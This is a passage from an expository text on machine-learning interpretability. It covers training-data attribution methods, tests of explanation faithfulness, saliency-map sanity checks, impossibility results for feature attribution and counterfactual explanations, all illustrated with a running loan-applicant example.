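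To build datamodels, introduced by Ilyas and colleagues (2022), a developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of examples in each subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. This measures the effect of real retraining, but requires a great many training runs. TRAK, a related method from Park and colleagues (2023), requires less computation. It treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients, compresses those gradients by random projection, and applies a form of the influence formula. It usually averages the results over several trained models.

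Data Shapley applies SHAP's formula to training examples instead of features. For the ten borrowers, we also have to choose what the model predicts with no data. If that is 0.50, each default gets +0.136 and each repaid loan gets −0.179, and the ten values add up to 0.10, the difference between the prediction from all ten loans (0.60) and 0.50. A default's value is about three times the effect of removing it, because the formula averages over datasets of every size, and one loan matters much more in a very small dataset. As with SHAP, there are too many subsets to list for real datasets, so developers have to sample them or find a shortcut.

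### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often compare these methods by their linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on random subsets of the data and predict each new model's output by adding up the scores that the method assigned to the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

We can calculate the score for the ten borrowers using random subsets of five. The influence estimates add 0.04 for each default and subtract 0.06 for each repaid loan, which puts the subsets in the right order and gives a perfect score of 1. But the predicted risks range from 0.40 to 0.80, while the actual risks range from 0.20 to 1.00. A high score therefore shows that a method can rank datasets by how much they would raise an output, but not that it can predict the size of the increase.

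### Why the theory fits neural networks poorly

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition, because developers stop training before the minimum and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. If the loss has zero curvature in any direction, the Hessian cannot be inverted.

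The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number *λ* to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. This in effect penalizes moving the parameters away from their current values. Deng and colleagues note in their survey that the accuracy of the scores is sensitive to *λ*, and that *λ* is hard to choose without a known right answer.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues found that the repaired formula roughly estimates the effect of adjusting the finished network to fit one example less well, while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. A network trained from scratch without the example could end up quite different, so an influence score can estimate this response well and still be a poor answer to the lender's question.

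Retraining a network without an example isn't a reliable way to measure that example's influence either. Two networks trained on identical data differ because training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order. When the dataset is large, these chance differences can be bigger than the effect of removing one example. For a reliable test, researchers have to average over many training runs or remove enough examples to have a clear effect.

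### Removing grammar and facts from the training data

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) took a collection of English text, removed every sentence in which they could detect a particular grammatical construction, and trained a new model on the rest. They then checked whether influence scores from the original model pointed to the removed sentences. Their models had the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

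Each test question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. The researchers used only the questions that the original model passed and the new one failed, since these probably depended on the removed sentences. They ranked the training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one.

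Three methods were tested. GradSim compares gradients and ignores the Hessian, TrackStar approximates the Hessian from the gradients, and K-FAC approximates it more closely, one layer at a time. The last three columns of the table below show, for the largest model, what share of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the removed construction. Guessing would get 50% of the questions right.

| Correct example | Questions passed, before and after removal | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
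|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars. | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore. | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| The boy hurt himself. | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was best on every construction, so approximating the Hessian well seems to be worth the effort. But BM25 was right every time on "himself" and similar words, where matching the word is enough, and was about as good as K-FAC on questions like "Which girls ran?". It did worse on the other two constructions.

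Even K-FAC's lower figures are far better than picking sentences at random, and many of its misses were still loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Some misses may also be errors in the test. Sindlinger and colleagues checked the filter for the "Which girls ran?" construction on 100 sentences. The filter found only 62% of the real cases, and only 62% of the sentences it picked out were real cases.

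The rankings in the table also depend on comparing the correct sentence with an incorrect one. For the "anymore" and "himself" questions, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked much worse. Someone tracing a real output would first have to make up a suitable wrong answer.

Facts were harder to trace than grammar. For facts, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts for the main collection of text, and at most 26% did for a second model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part. The model may have learned some answers just from how often a place name appears.

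The fact test is weaker than the grammar test, because removing the sentences often failed to remove the fact. The Wikipedia model correctly predicted 659 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported, and it still predicted 398 of these correctly after the removal. It predicted another 158 facts correctly only after the removal. Because so many predictions changed in this unexpected direction, some of the 261 facts that the model lost were probably lost for reasons unrelated to the sentences that stated them. This would make the methods look worse than they are. Each setting also used a single training run.

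### Tracing fictitious facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by inventing the facts (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). They trained an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. Because these functions could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data, the researchers knew which documents taught it each fact. They measured each method's recall. If 50 documents teach a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that appear in the method's top 50.

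With one document per fact, recall was about 0.9 for TRAK and 0.70 for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods never reached 0.35. When the researchers added decoys, documents worded like the test question but about an irrelevant function, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, but the test favors it because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents.

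Some of this decline might be reasonable. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, so a method that correctly estimates the effect of removal should give them all low scores. Recall instead measures whether a method finds the documents that state the fact. But redundancy can't explain all of the decline, because Yu and colleagues recovered most of the missing documents by changing how the methods calculate scores.

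They traced the problem to dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the usual score averages them with everything else. The usual loss makes this worse. It is the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. A model that has seen a fact 50 times predicts the crucial token confidently, so that token barely counts. The researchers replaced the cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The two gradients are related by

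∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − *p*) × ∇(negative log-odds)

At *p* = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is only a hundredth of the other loss's gradient. A second change was to score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. For a simple method that multiplies gradients, tested with decoys and 50 documents per fact, recall started at 0.01. Selecting tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

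The improvement also appeared when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked documents from an existing dataset of real facts and retrained the model. With the most documents deleted, the new loss increased the drop in the model's accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the new loss and token selection together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Selecting tokens made little difference here, so the new loss looks like the more dependable change. The right number of tokens also varied between tasks, and in real use there are no known correct answers to help choose it.

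### Agreement between methods

When two methods trace the same output to different training examples, the user has little basis for choosing between them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five datasets. They grouped the methods by whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's text embeddings, or shared words.

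Methods from different groups mostly disagreed. One test measured how often one method's scores predicted which of two random training documents another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same group. Among pairs from different groups, only word-matching and embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

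Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more even when their full rankings are nearly uncorrelated. This is hard to accept as stated, since a full ranking is a collection of such comparisons. Two rankings that agree on 75% of random pairs have a Kendall rank correlation of 0.5. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranks everything backwards also counts as a good predictor. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from rankings that match on some queries and are reversed on others.

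Low agreement between methods doesn't show that any of them is wrong, because they measure different things. But if a lender tells an applicant that certain loans in the training data shaped her score, the list may depend heavily on the method the lender picked.

### Tabular foundation models

Tracing is much easier for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which take the lender's training table as part of their input. The lender can delete a row, run the model again and see how the prediction changes. This answers the question at the start of this section exactly, and it requires one extra run per past loan but no retraining. It covers only the lender's own table, not the data the model's developer used for pretraining.

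*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among its training rows. At a late layer, its attention concentrates on a few rows. Weighting those rows' outcomes by attention and adding them up gives probabilities close to the model's own, with an average correlation of 0.89 across 49 datasets. When the researchers forced the model to attend to all rows equally at that layer, its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49.

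TabICLv2, another model with about the same accuracy, behaves as though it averaged its internal representations of everyone who defaulted, did the same for everyone who repaid, and chose the group whose average was closer to the applicant. This rule was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the model itself. TabPFNv2's voting rule, applied to TabICLv2, was right only 47.0% of the time. So a lender using TabPFNv2 could explain a prediction by pointing to particular past borrowers, but in TabICLv2 each borrower seems to affect the prediction mainly through a group average.

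Biloš and colleagues present these rules as descriptions of how the models behave, not as claims about their internal computation. The rules failed at least one of the paper's standards for a faithful description on 9 of the 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and on 6 for TabICLv2. A row's weight in the vote is not the same as the effect of deleting it, because each row can also change how the network represents the others. The lender can check that effect by deleting the row.

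Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use the rows to build a more readable model. They fit one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole table. For each new applicant, they then use TabICLv2's representations to find similar past borrowers and fit a linear correction to them. The prediction is the sum of the two models, so the applicant can see exactly what each feature contributed. In 386 comparisons on standard datasets, the method's accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points below TabICLv2's, and it beat the boosted-tree model CatBoost in 266. But the coefficients are fitted to TabICLv2's predictions rather than the recorded outcomes, and how the method chooses similar borrowers remains opaque.

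### Finding bad data and choosing better data

Influence scores can help find mislabelled examples. Koh and Liang proposed starting with the examples that have the most influence on their own loss, because a model can often fit a wrong label only by relying on that example. Among the ten borrowers, this self-influence is 0.036 for a repaid loan and 0.016 for a default. The repaid loans rank first only because they are the minority. A high score can therefore mean that an example is unusual rather than mislabelled, so someone still has to check the record.

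If a clerk recorded a repaid loan as a default, the lender should correct the record rather than delete it. Deleting it lowers the predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.556, while correcting it lowers the risk to 0.50. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar but larger contrast in language models. They used influence scores to choose the 2.5% of training examples expected to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers had a strong effect, stronger than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen examples. The scores helped identify which examples to rewrite, but failed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight, which is what the formula estimates.

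Developers also use attribution to choose training data. In their study of unrolling, Deng and colleagues found that choosing examples by their estimated effect over the next few training steps often worked as well as or better than choosing them by their estimated effect on the finished model, because errors in the estimates accumulate over fewer steps.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to make a language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of training documents with the highest influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents had scored highly because of common function words or a few odd tokens in otherwise harmless text. Targeting the toxic passages themselves, about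 2% of the tokens, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little harm to the model's fluency.

Matlin and colleagues use this case to argue that claims about which data contributed to an output need different evidence from claims about why the data contributed or what would happen if the data changed. They also point out that an example that taught a model something important may be worthless in the next round of training, because the model has already learned it.

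For the refused applicant, a high score for an old loan is a reason to check that loan's record. The score doesn't prove that the record is wrong, that she would have been approved without it, or that somebody else's default is a fair reason to refuse her.

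## Testing whether an explanation is correct

An explanation method will produce numbers for any model, even if they describe it poorly. Researchers can't check these numbers against the rules of a real black box, so they change something about the case or the model and see whether the result fits the explanation. There are several ways to do this, all of which can give misleading results.

### Changing features and watching the output

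The most direct way to test an explanation is to change a feature and run the model again. If the explanation ranks that feature highly, the output should change a lot. For our applicant, we can replace one feature at a time with the reference applicant's value and subtract each new score from her score of 50.

| Feature replaced | New score | Effect of her own value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
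| Missed payment | 60 | −10 | −35 |
| High income | 20 | +30 | +15 |
| Short history | 50 | 0 | −10 |

Income ranks first in this test, while the missed payment ranks first by Shapley value. The Shapley values can still be correct, because the two columns measure different things. Each one-at-a-time effect is the change in her score if one fact about her were different. The Shapley values divide the 30-point fall from the reference applicant's score to hers among the features, so they also count what each feature does in combinations that don't apply to her. The one-at-a-time effects add up to +20, so they can't be shares of a 30-point fall.

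A test that changes several features at once can favor either list. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyze eight tests, including one called infidelity:

E<sub>I</sub>[ (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])² ]

Here *I* is a change to the case, *s* is the model's score and *φ* is the list of contributions. For our applicant, we add up the contributions of the features we replaced, then square the difference between that total and the actual change in score. A lower result means the explanation is better by this measure.

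| Replacements tested | One-at-a-time effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0 | 317 |
| All three together | 2,500 | 0 |
| All seven combinations, equally weighted | 543 | 271 |

Whoever chooses the replacements therefore chooses the winner.

With images, researchers usually remove or restore many pixels in the order the explanation ranks them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the insertion curve, which starts from an image such as a blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked parts first. If the ranking is good, the model's output should rise quickly. But the model was probably never trained on half-blurred photographs, so some of the change may come from the image being unusual rather than from the pixels removed or restored.

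### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations just name a set of important features, *R*. There are two common tests for these, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text in 2020:

- **Sufficiency** = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept). Lower is better, because *R* should be enough to support the output.
- **Comprehensiveness** = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed). Higher is better, because the output should depend on *R*.

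Let *s* be 1 if the lender refuses and 0 if it approves, and let *R* be the missed payment. If we keep only the missed payment and set the other features to the reference values, the score is 20 and the lender still refuses, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. If we remove the missed payment, the score is 60 and the lender approves, so comprehensiveness is 1, also the best possible value.

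The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests conflict when features can substitute for each other. For example, a lender might approve anyone who has a home or a guarantor, and an explanation might name only the home for an applicant who has both. The explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score because the home alone is enough for approval, but the worst possible comprehensiveness score because removing the home doesn't change the decision. If the lender requires both, the scores reverse. The explanation is equally incomplete in both cases because it omits the guarantor, but a person who ran only one test could call it perfect.

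These scores also depend on the model, so they can change even when the explanation method stays the same. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, used SHAP to explain a language model that predicts which rights applicants to the European Court of Human Rights say a state violated. After they added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping, the model classified cases as well as before and was no fairer, but sufficiency got worse in all five training runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The sufficiency score can't show whether SHAP became worse at identifying the important words or the model began to rely on more words.

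### Retraining without the top features

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. They retrained the network so that the test images would resemble the ones it had learned from. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

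This test can mislead because it measures what a new model can learn from the remaining features, which may differ from what the original model used. Suppose that, in the 100 training loans, all 11 borrowers with a missed payment and a lower income also have a short credit history. If the lender deletes missed payments from the data and retrains, the new model can refuse everyone with a lower income and a short history and still be right on 85 of the 100 loans, as before. The test would suggest that missed payments don't matter, although the original model refuses people only because of missed payments.

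### Randomising the model

A different approach is to wreck the model and see whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, it can't have depended on anything the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into two tests for saliency maps, which show each pixel's attribution as an image:

1. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working down, and compare the new maps with the originals.
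2. Shuffle the labels in the training data, train a network until it has memorized over 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights the regions that matter to the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. People had presumably trusted them because a clear outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird".

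With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when they kept the signs but stayed high when they ignored them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT is also sensitive to randomised weights.

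Later work showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on it, but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and observed how the model's output changed.

One is that noise scores well. A common measure of how similar two maps are, called SSIM, contains the factor

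(2*σ<sub>AB</sub>* + *C*) / (*σ<sub>A</sub>*² + *σ<sub>B</sub>*² + *C*)

where *σ<sub>AB</sub>* is the covariance between maps *A* and *B*, *σ<sub>A</sub>*² and *σ<sub>B</sub>*² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the measure rates them as very different, which counts as a pass. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and this may be part of why they do so well.

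A faithful saliency map shouldn't change completely when the weights in a model's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random, so the map should leave the lake blank in both cases.

Results also vary with the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed once the images were designed to contain more than one object.

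An explanation method that truly fails to respond to the model is useless for explaining it, but passing the weight randomisation test is weak evidence that a method is correct. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the test as a complementary check and cites the problems that Binder and colleagues found. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining models of the Earth's climate and weather systems, adds a useful control. It randomises the weights with five different seeds and compares the random models' explanations with each other as well as with the trained model's. The trained model's explanations resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other, as one would hope if training had made a difference.

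*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general statistical test for findings about a model's internals, which compares them with results from randomised networks. The paper applies the test to probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations. The comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

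### Small input changes and known causes

Another common test is to change the case slightly, compute the explanation again, and see whether it stays about the same. If the reasons for a refusal change when an applicant's income goes up by a dollar, it's hard to know how she should interpret them. But passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since an explanation that is identical for everybody would pass. And sometimes the explanation should change. If a decision tree splits on an income of $50,000, people who earn $49,999 and $50,001 take different branches, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that.

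Researchers can test an explanation most directly by building a model whose reasons they already know. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, some images contained both a shape and a digit. The researchers trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit, so a good saliency map should highlight only the object that determined the label. The methods they tried did this.

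Tests on artificial tabular data have been less encouraging. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on data with known correct explanations. According to their conference abstract, correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did, and LIME's explanations became particularly poor as the number of features grew.

Someone who plants a cause has to check that the model uses it, since the model may have learned to get the right answers another way. A method that finds a simple planted cause may still miss a complicated one. Even knowing exactly how a model works doesn't always settle which explanation is correct. We know every rule in the lending model, and methods still give different answers about the applicant's credit history.

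All of these tests concern the model, not the people it scores. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that an accurate model with a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world but can't confirm them without outside evidence. For example, missed payments might predict default without causing it.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two explanations and turned the answers into six measures. We can apply these measures to the two lists for our applicant, ranking features by the absolute value of their numbers.

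| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two features that both lists include | 1 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but the signs must match | 1 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but the positions must match | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Both signs and positions must match | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all three features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

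Someone could truthfully report either that the two explanations agree perfectly or that they don't agree at all. If the lender gives only one reason, the explanations differ completely, because one names income and the other names the missed payment.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. In an online study, data scientists often handled such disagreements with ad hoc rules, such as choosing a method they already liked.

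*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) partly explains why explanation methods disagree. It shows that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the case being explained. The methods differ in which nearby cases they use and how they measure the error, so they can disagree even when each finds the best approximation by its own criteria. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) argues that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect which features matter locally, even when the values are exact and the features are independent.

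### Choosing between tests

Picking the explanation that does best on a test of faithfulness doesn't settle these disagreements, because different tests rank the explanations differently, as the infidelity scores for our applicant show. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this happens because faithfulness is only partly defined. A list of features could mean that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and we can't test the explanation properly until someone specifies which is meant.

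A test that compares altered cases with the original involves three choices: which altered cases to use, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can justify some of these choices.

When US lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values measured against an approved applicant. In their illustration, this approved applicant has a favorable value, at the 75th percentile, for every feature. Shanklin and colleagues think someone close to the cutoff would be a better comparison, because the notice is supposed to show where the refused applicant fell short. One method in the official guidance similarly compares the refused applicant with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the passing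 score.

This choice can make a big difference to our applicant. In the lending model, the lowest approved score is 60, and two kinds of people get it. The first differs from her only in having no missed payment. Compared with that person, the Shapley values and the one-at-a-time effects are identical: −10 for the missed payment and 0 for everything else. The second has no missed payment and a lower income than hers. Compared with that person, the results differ. The Shapley values are −25 for the missed payment and +15 for income, and the one-at-a-time effects are −10 and +30.

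The purpose of the notice doesn't determine how to treat features that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to a measure of risk, though neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between the first two features, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet lowering her credit use alone would remove all 4 points. If her credit use was recorded incorrectly because of a clerical error, she would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

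Measuring the effect of changing one feature at a time would solve this case but fail in others. If a lender imposes a penalty for either of two problems and an applicant has both, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither problem any weight. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. Their approach leaves the choice of test to the lender but requires the lender to state what its explanation is supposed to mean before grading it.

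### When an explanation is informative

An explanation can also be true but give almost no information, such as "The lender refused you because the model refused you." *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an informative explanation as one that narrows down what the model could be.

In the lending example, the lender approves or refuses each of eight kinds of applicant, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible sets of decisions. Once we know that the lender refuses our applicant, 128 remain, and an explanation that only repeats this refusal doesn't reduce that number. The rule "it refuses everyone with a missed payment" fixes three more decisions, which leaves 16.

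Counting doesn't work for models with continuous features, because there are infinitely many. Günther and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models *F* can match pure chance. Pick *n* random cases, give each a label *σ<sub>i</sub>* of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and find the model in the set that fits the labels best:

*R<sub>n</sub>*(*F*) = E[ sup<sub>f∈F</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *σ<sub>i</sub>* *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ]

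One test of whether an explanation is informative compares two sets of models. The first contains every model that gives a loan applicant, for example, the same output as the model being explained. The second contains only those that also give her the same explanation. If the second set can fit random labels as well as the first, the explanation is uninformative. The result depends on which models were considered possible to begin with.

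| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree with a fixed maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree with a fixed maximum depth |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree with a fixed maximum depth |

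A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Software that generates these explanations typically finds a nearby case with a different decision, which shows how the model behaves at one more point. A very flexible model can give that decision at that point and still behave in any way elsewhere.

The SHAP result is more surprising because SHAP uses the model's behavior far from the applicant. Apart from the model's average output, though, it uses only cases that share at least one exact feature value with her. If features are continuous, randomly chosen cases almost never share one. A deep enough tree can therefore put each random case in its own tiny leaf, give it any output, and set the outputs elsewhere to produce whatever SHAP values are needed.

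Two kinds of explanation remain informative for trees of any depth. One is an anchor that holds without exception for some share of applicants. The other is the closest possible counterfactual, because it guarantees that every closer case gets the same decision as the original case. Both describe a whole region rather than a single point. However, practical counterfactual tools don't guarantee that they have found the closest case.

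Gradients can also become informative if they are guaranteed to be stable, meaning that within some distance of the applicant, the gradient changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. This works even for functions that could otherwise curve arbitrarily fast, as long as the size of their gradients is limited. Testing stability is therefore useful, but trying a few small changes isn't enough, because the guarantee has to cover every case within that distance.

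Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and other high-risk uses unless the developer can show that the model is simple or the explanation stable. This seems a bit too strong, because their definition counts an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount. A model made of 500 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree of depth at most 3,000, so SHAP is technically informative about it, but the proof needs at least 2<sup>3000</sup> random cases to detect the reduction. Measuring how much an explanation reduces complexity would be more useful, but they leave this to future work.

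### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an applicant can tell from a feature's contribution if raising that feature would raise her score. This question is closer to what she wants to know.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. Complete methods give contributions that add up to the difference from the reference output. Linear methods treat each feature separately when the model is just a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. If the possible models include enough functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do, then any rule for reading the contributions satisfies

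specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the rule must distinguish models in which raising income helps from models in which it hurts. Sensitivity is the worst-case rate at which it recognizes the first kind, and specificity is the same rate for the second. A coin flip gets 0.5 for each, and no rule can exceed 0.5 on one without falling below 0.5 on the other.

A feature can have a positive contribution even when raising it lowers the output, as in the single-feature model from the discussion of LIME. That model outputs *x* up to 5 and 20 − 3*x* after that. At *x* = 6 the output is 2, so against a reference of 0, any complete method has to give the feature +2. But raising *x* to 6.5 lowers the output to 0.5. The contribution reflects the total change in output between the reference and the applicant, while she wants to know what a small change from her current value would do. Bilodeau and colleagues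 prove that for any contribution and any behavior near the applicant, there is a model that has both, because the model's output can vary between the reference and her value in whatever way produces that contribution.

### Whether the theorems apply to real models

These results cover huge classes of functions, including many that no training algorithm would produce, and real models may be much more regular. Günther and colleagues themselves cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, whose gradients may carry real information. Bilodeau and colleagues also accept that their proof doesn't rule out help from the structure of real data and training.

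They tested this by training neural networks on five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three sets of images. They then used each explanation method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because those networks were fairly simple and the questions were about small changes. On images, every method was close to guessing.

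So the reply is partly right, but regularity seems to help local methods more than SHAP. Simplicity isn't always enough either. Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for a family of one-feature polynomials, a complete and linear method gives the feature's contribution the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that feature attributions can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

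For a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered cases instead of using an attribution. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect over 90% of models sensitive to a 10-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for every question. But if our applicant wants to know whether a longer credit history would help her, the lender can change that one feature and run the model once.

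## Giving an affected person reasons they can use

The lender can run the model once more and tell our applicant that a longer credit history would leave her score at 50. She would probably rather know what would have got her the loan. The lender can find this out by searching through altered versions of her application for one that the model approves.

### Searching for the nearest approved case

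In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people the result of such a search, which they called a counterfactual explanation. They wanted people to be able to understand and challenge a decision without looking inside the model. Their method finds an altered case *x′* that minimizes

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered case, *y′* is the output the person wants, and *d* measures how far the altered case is from the real one, *x*. The software raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*.

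The lending model distinguishes only seven other kinds of applicant, so the lender can check them all. Removing the missed payment raises her score to 60, which is enough for approval. If the missed payment stays, no change to her income or history raises her score above 50. The explanation is therefore "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved you."

With more features, the smallest change that would get an applicant approved depends on how the lender measures distance. Suppose another lender would approve a man if he earned $10,000 more or owed $6,000 less. In dollars, the change in debt is smaller. But if applicants' incomes typically differ by $20,000 and their debts by $5,000, the raise is half a typical difference and the debt reduction is 1.2 typical differences, so the raise is smaller by that measure. Either change would get him approved, but the lender's choice of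 units determines which one it tells him about.

The nearest approved case may also be impossible, such as an unemployed applicant with a high salary. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) warn that counterfactual methods depend heavily on assumptions about which features can change independently. Based on the literature rather than a new test, they also give DiCE, a popular tool, the lowest possible rating for stability, because its search starts at random and can return different counterfactuals. A lender could avoid impossible cases by searching only among real past applicants, but then the explanation would reveal somebody else's finances.

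### Changes a person can make

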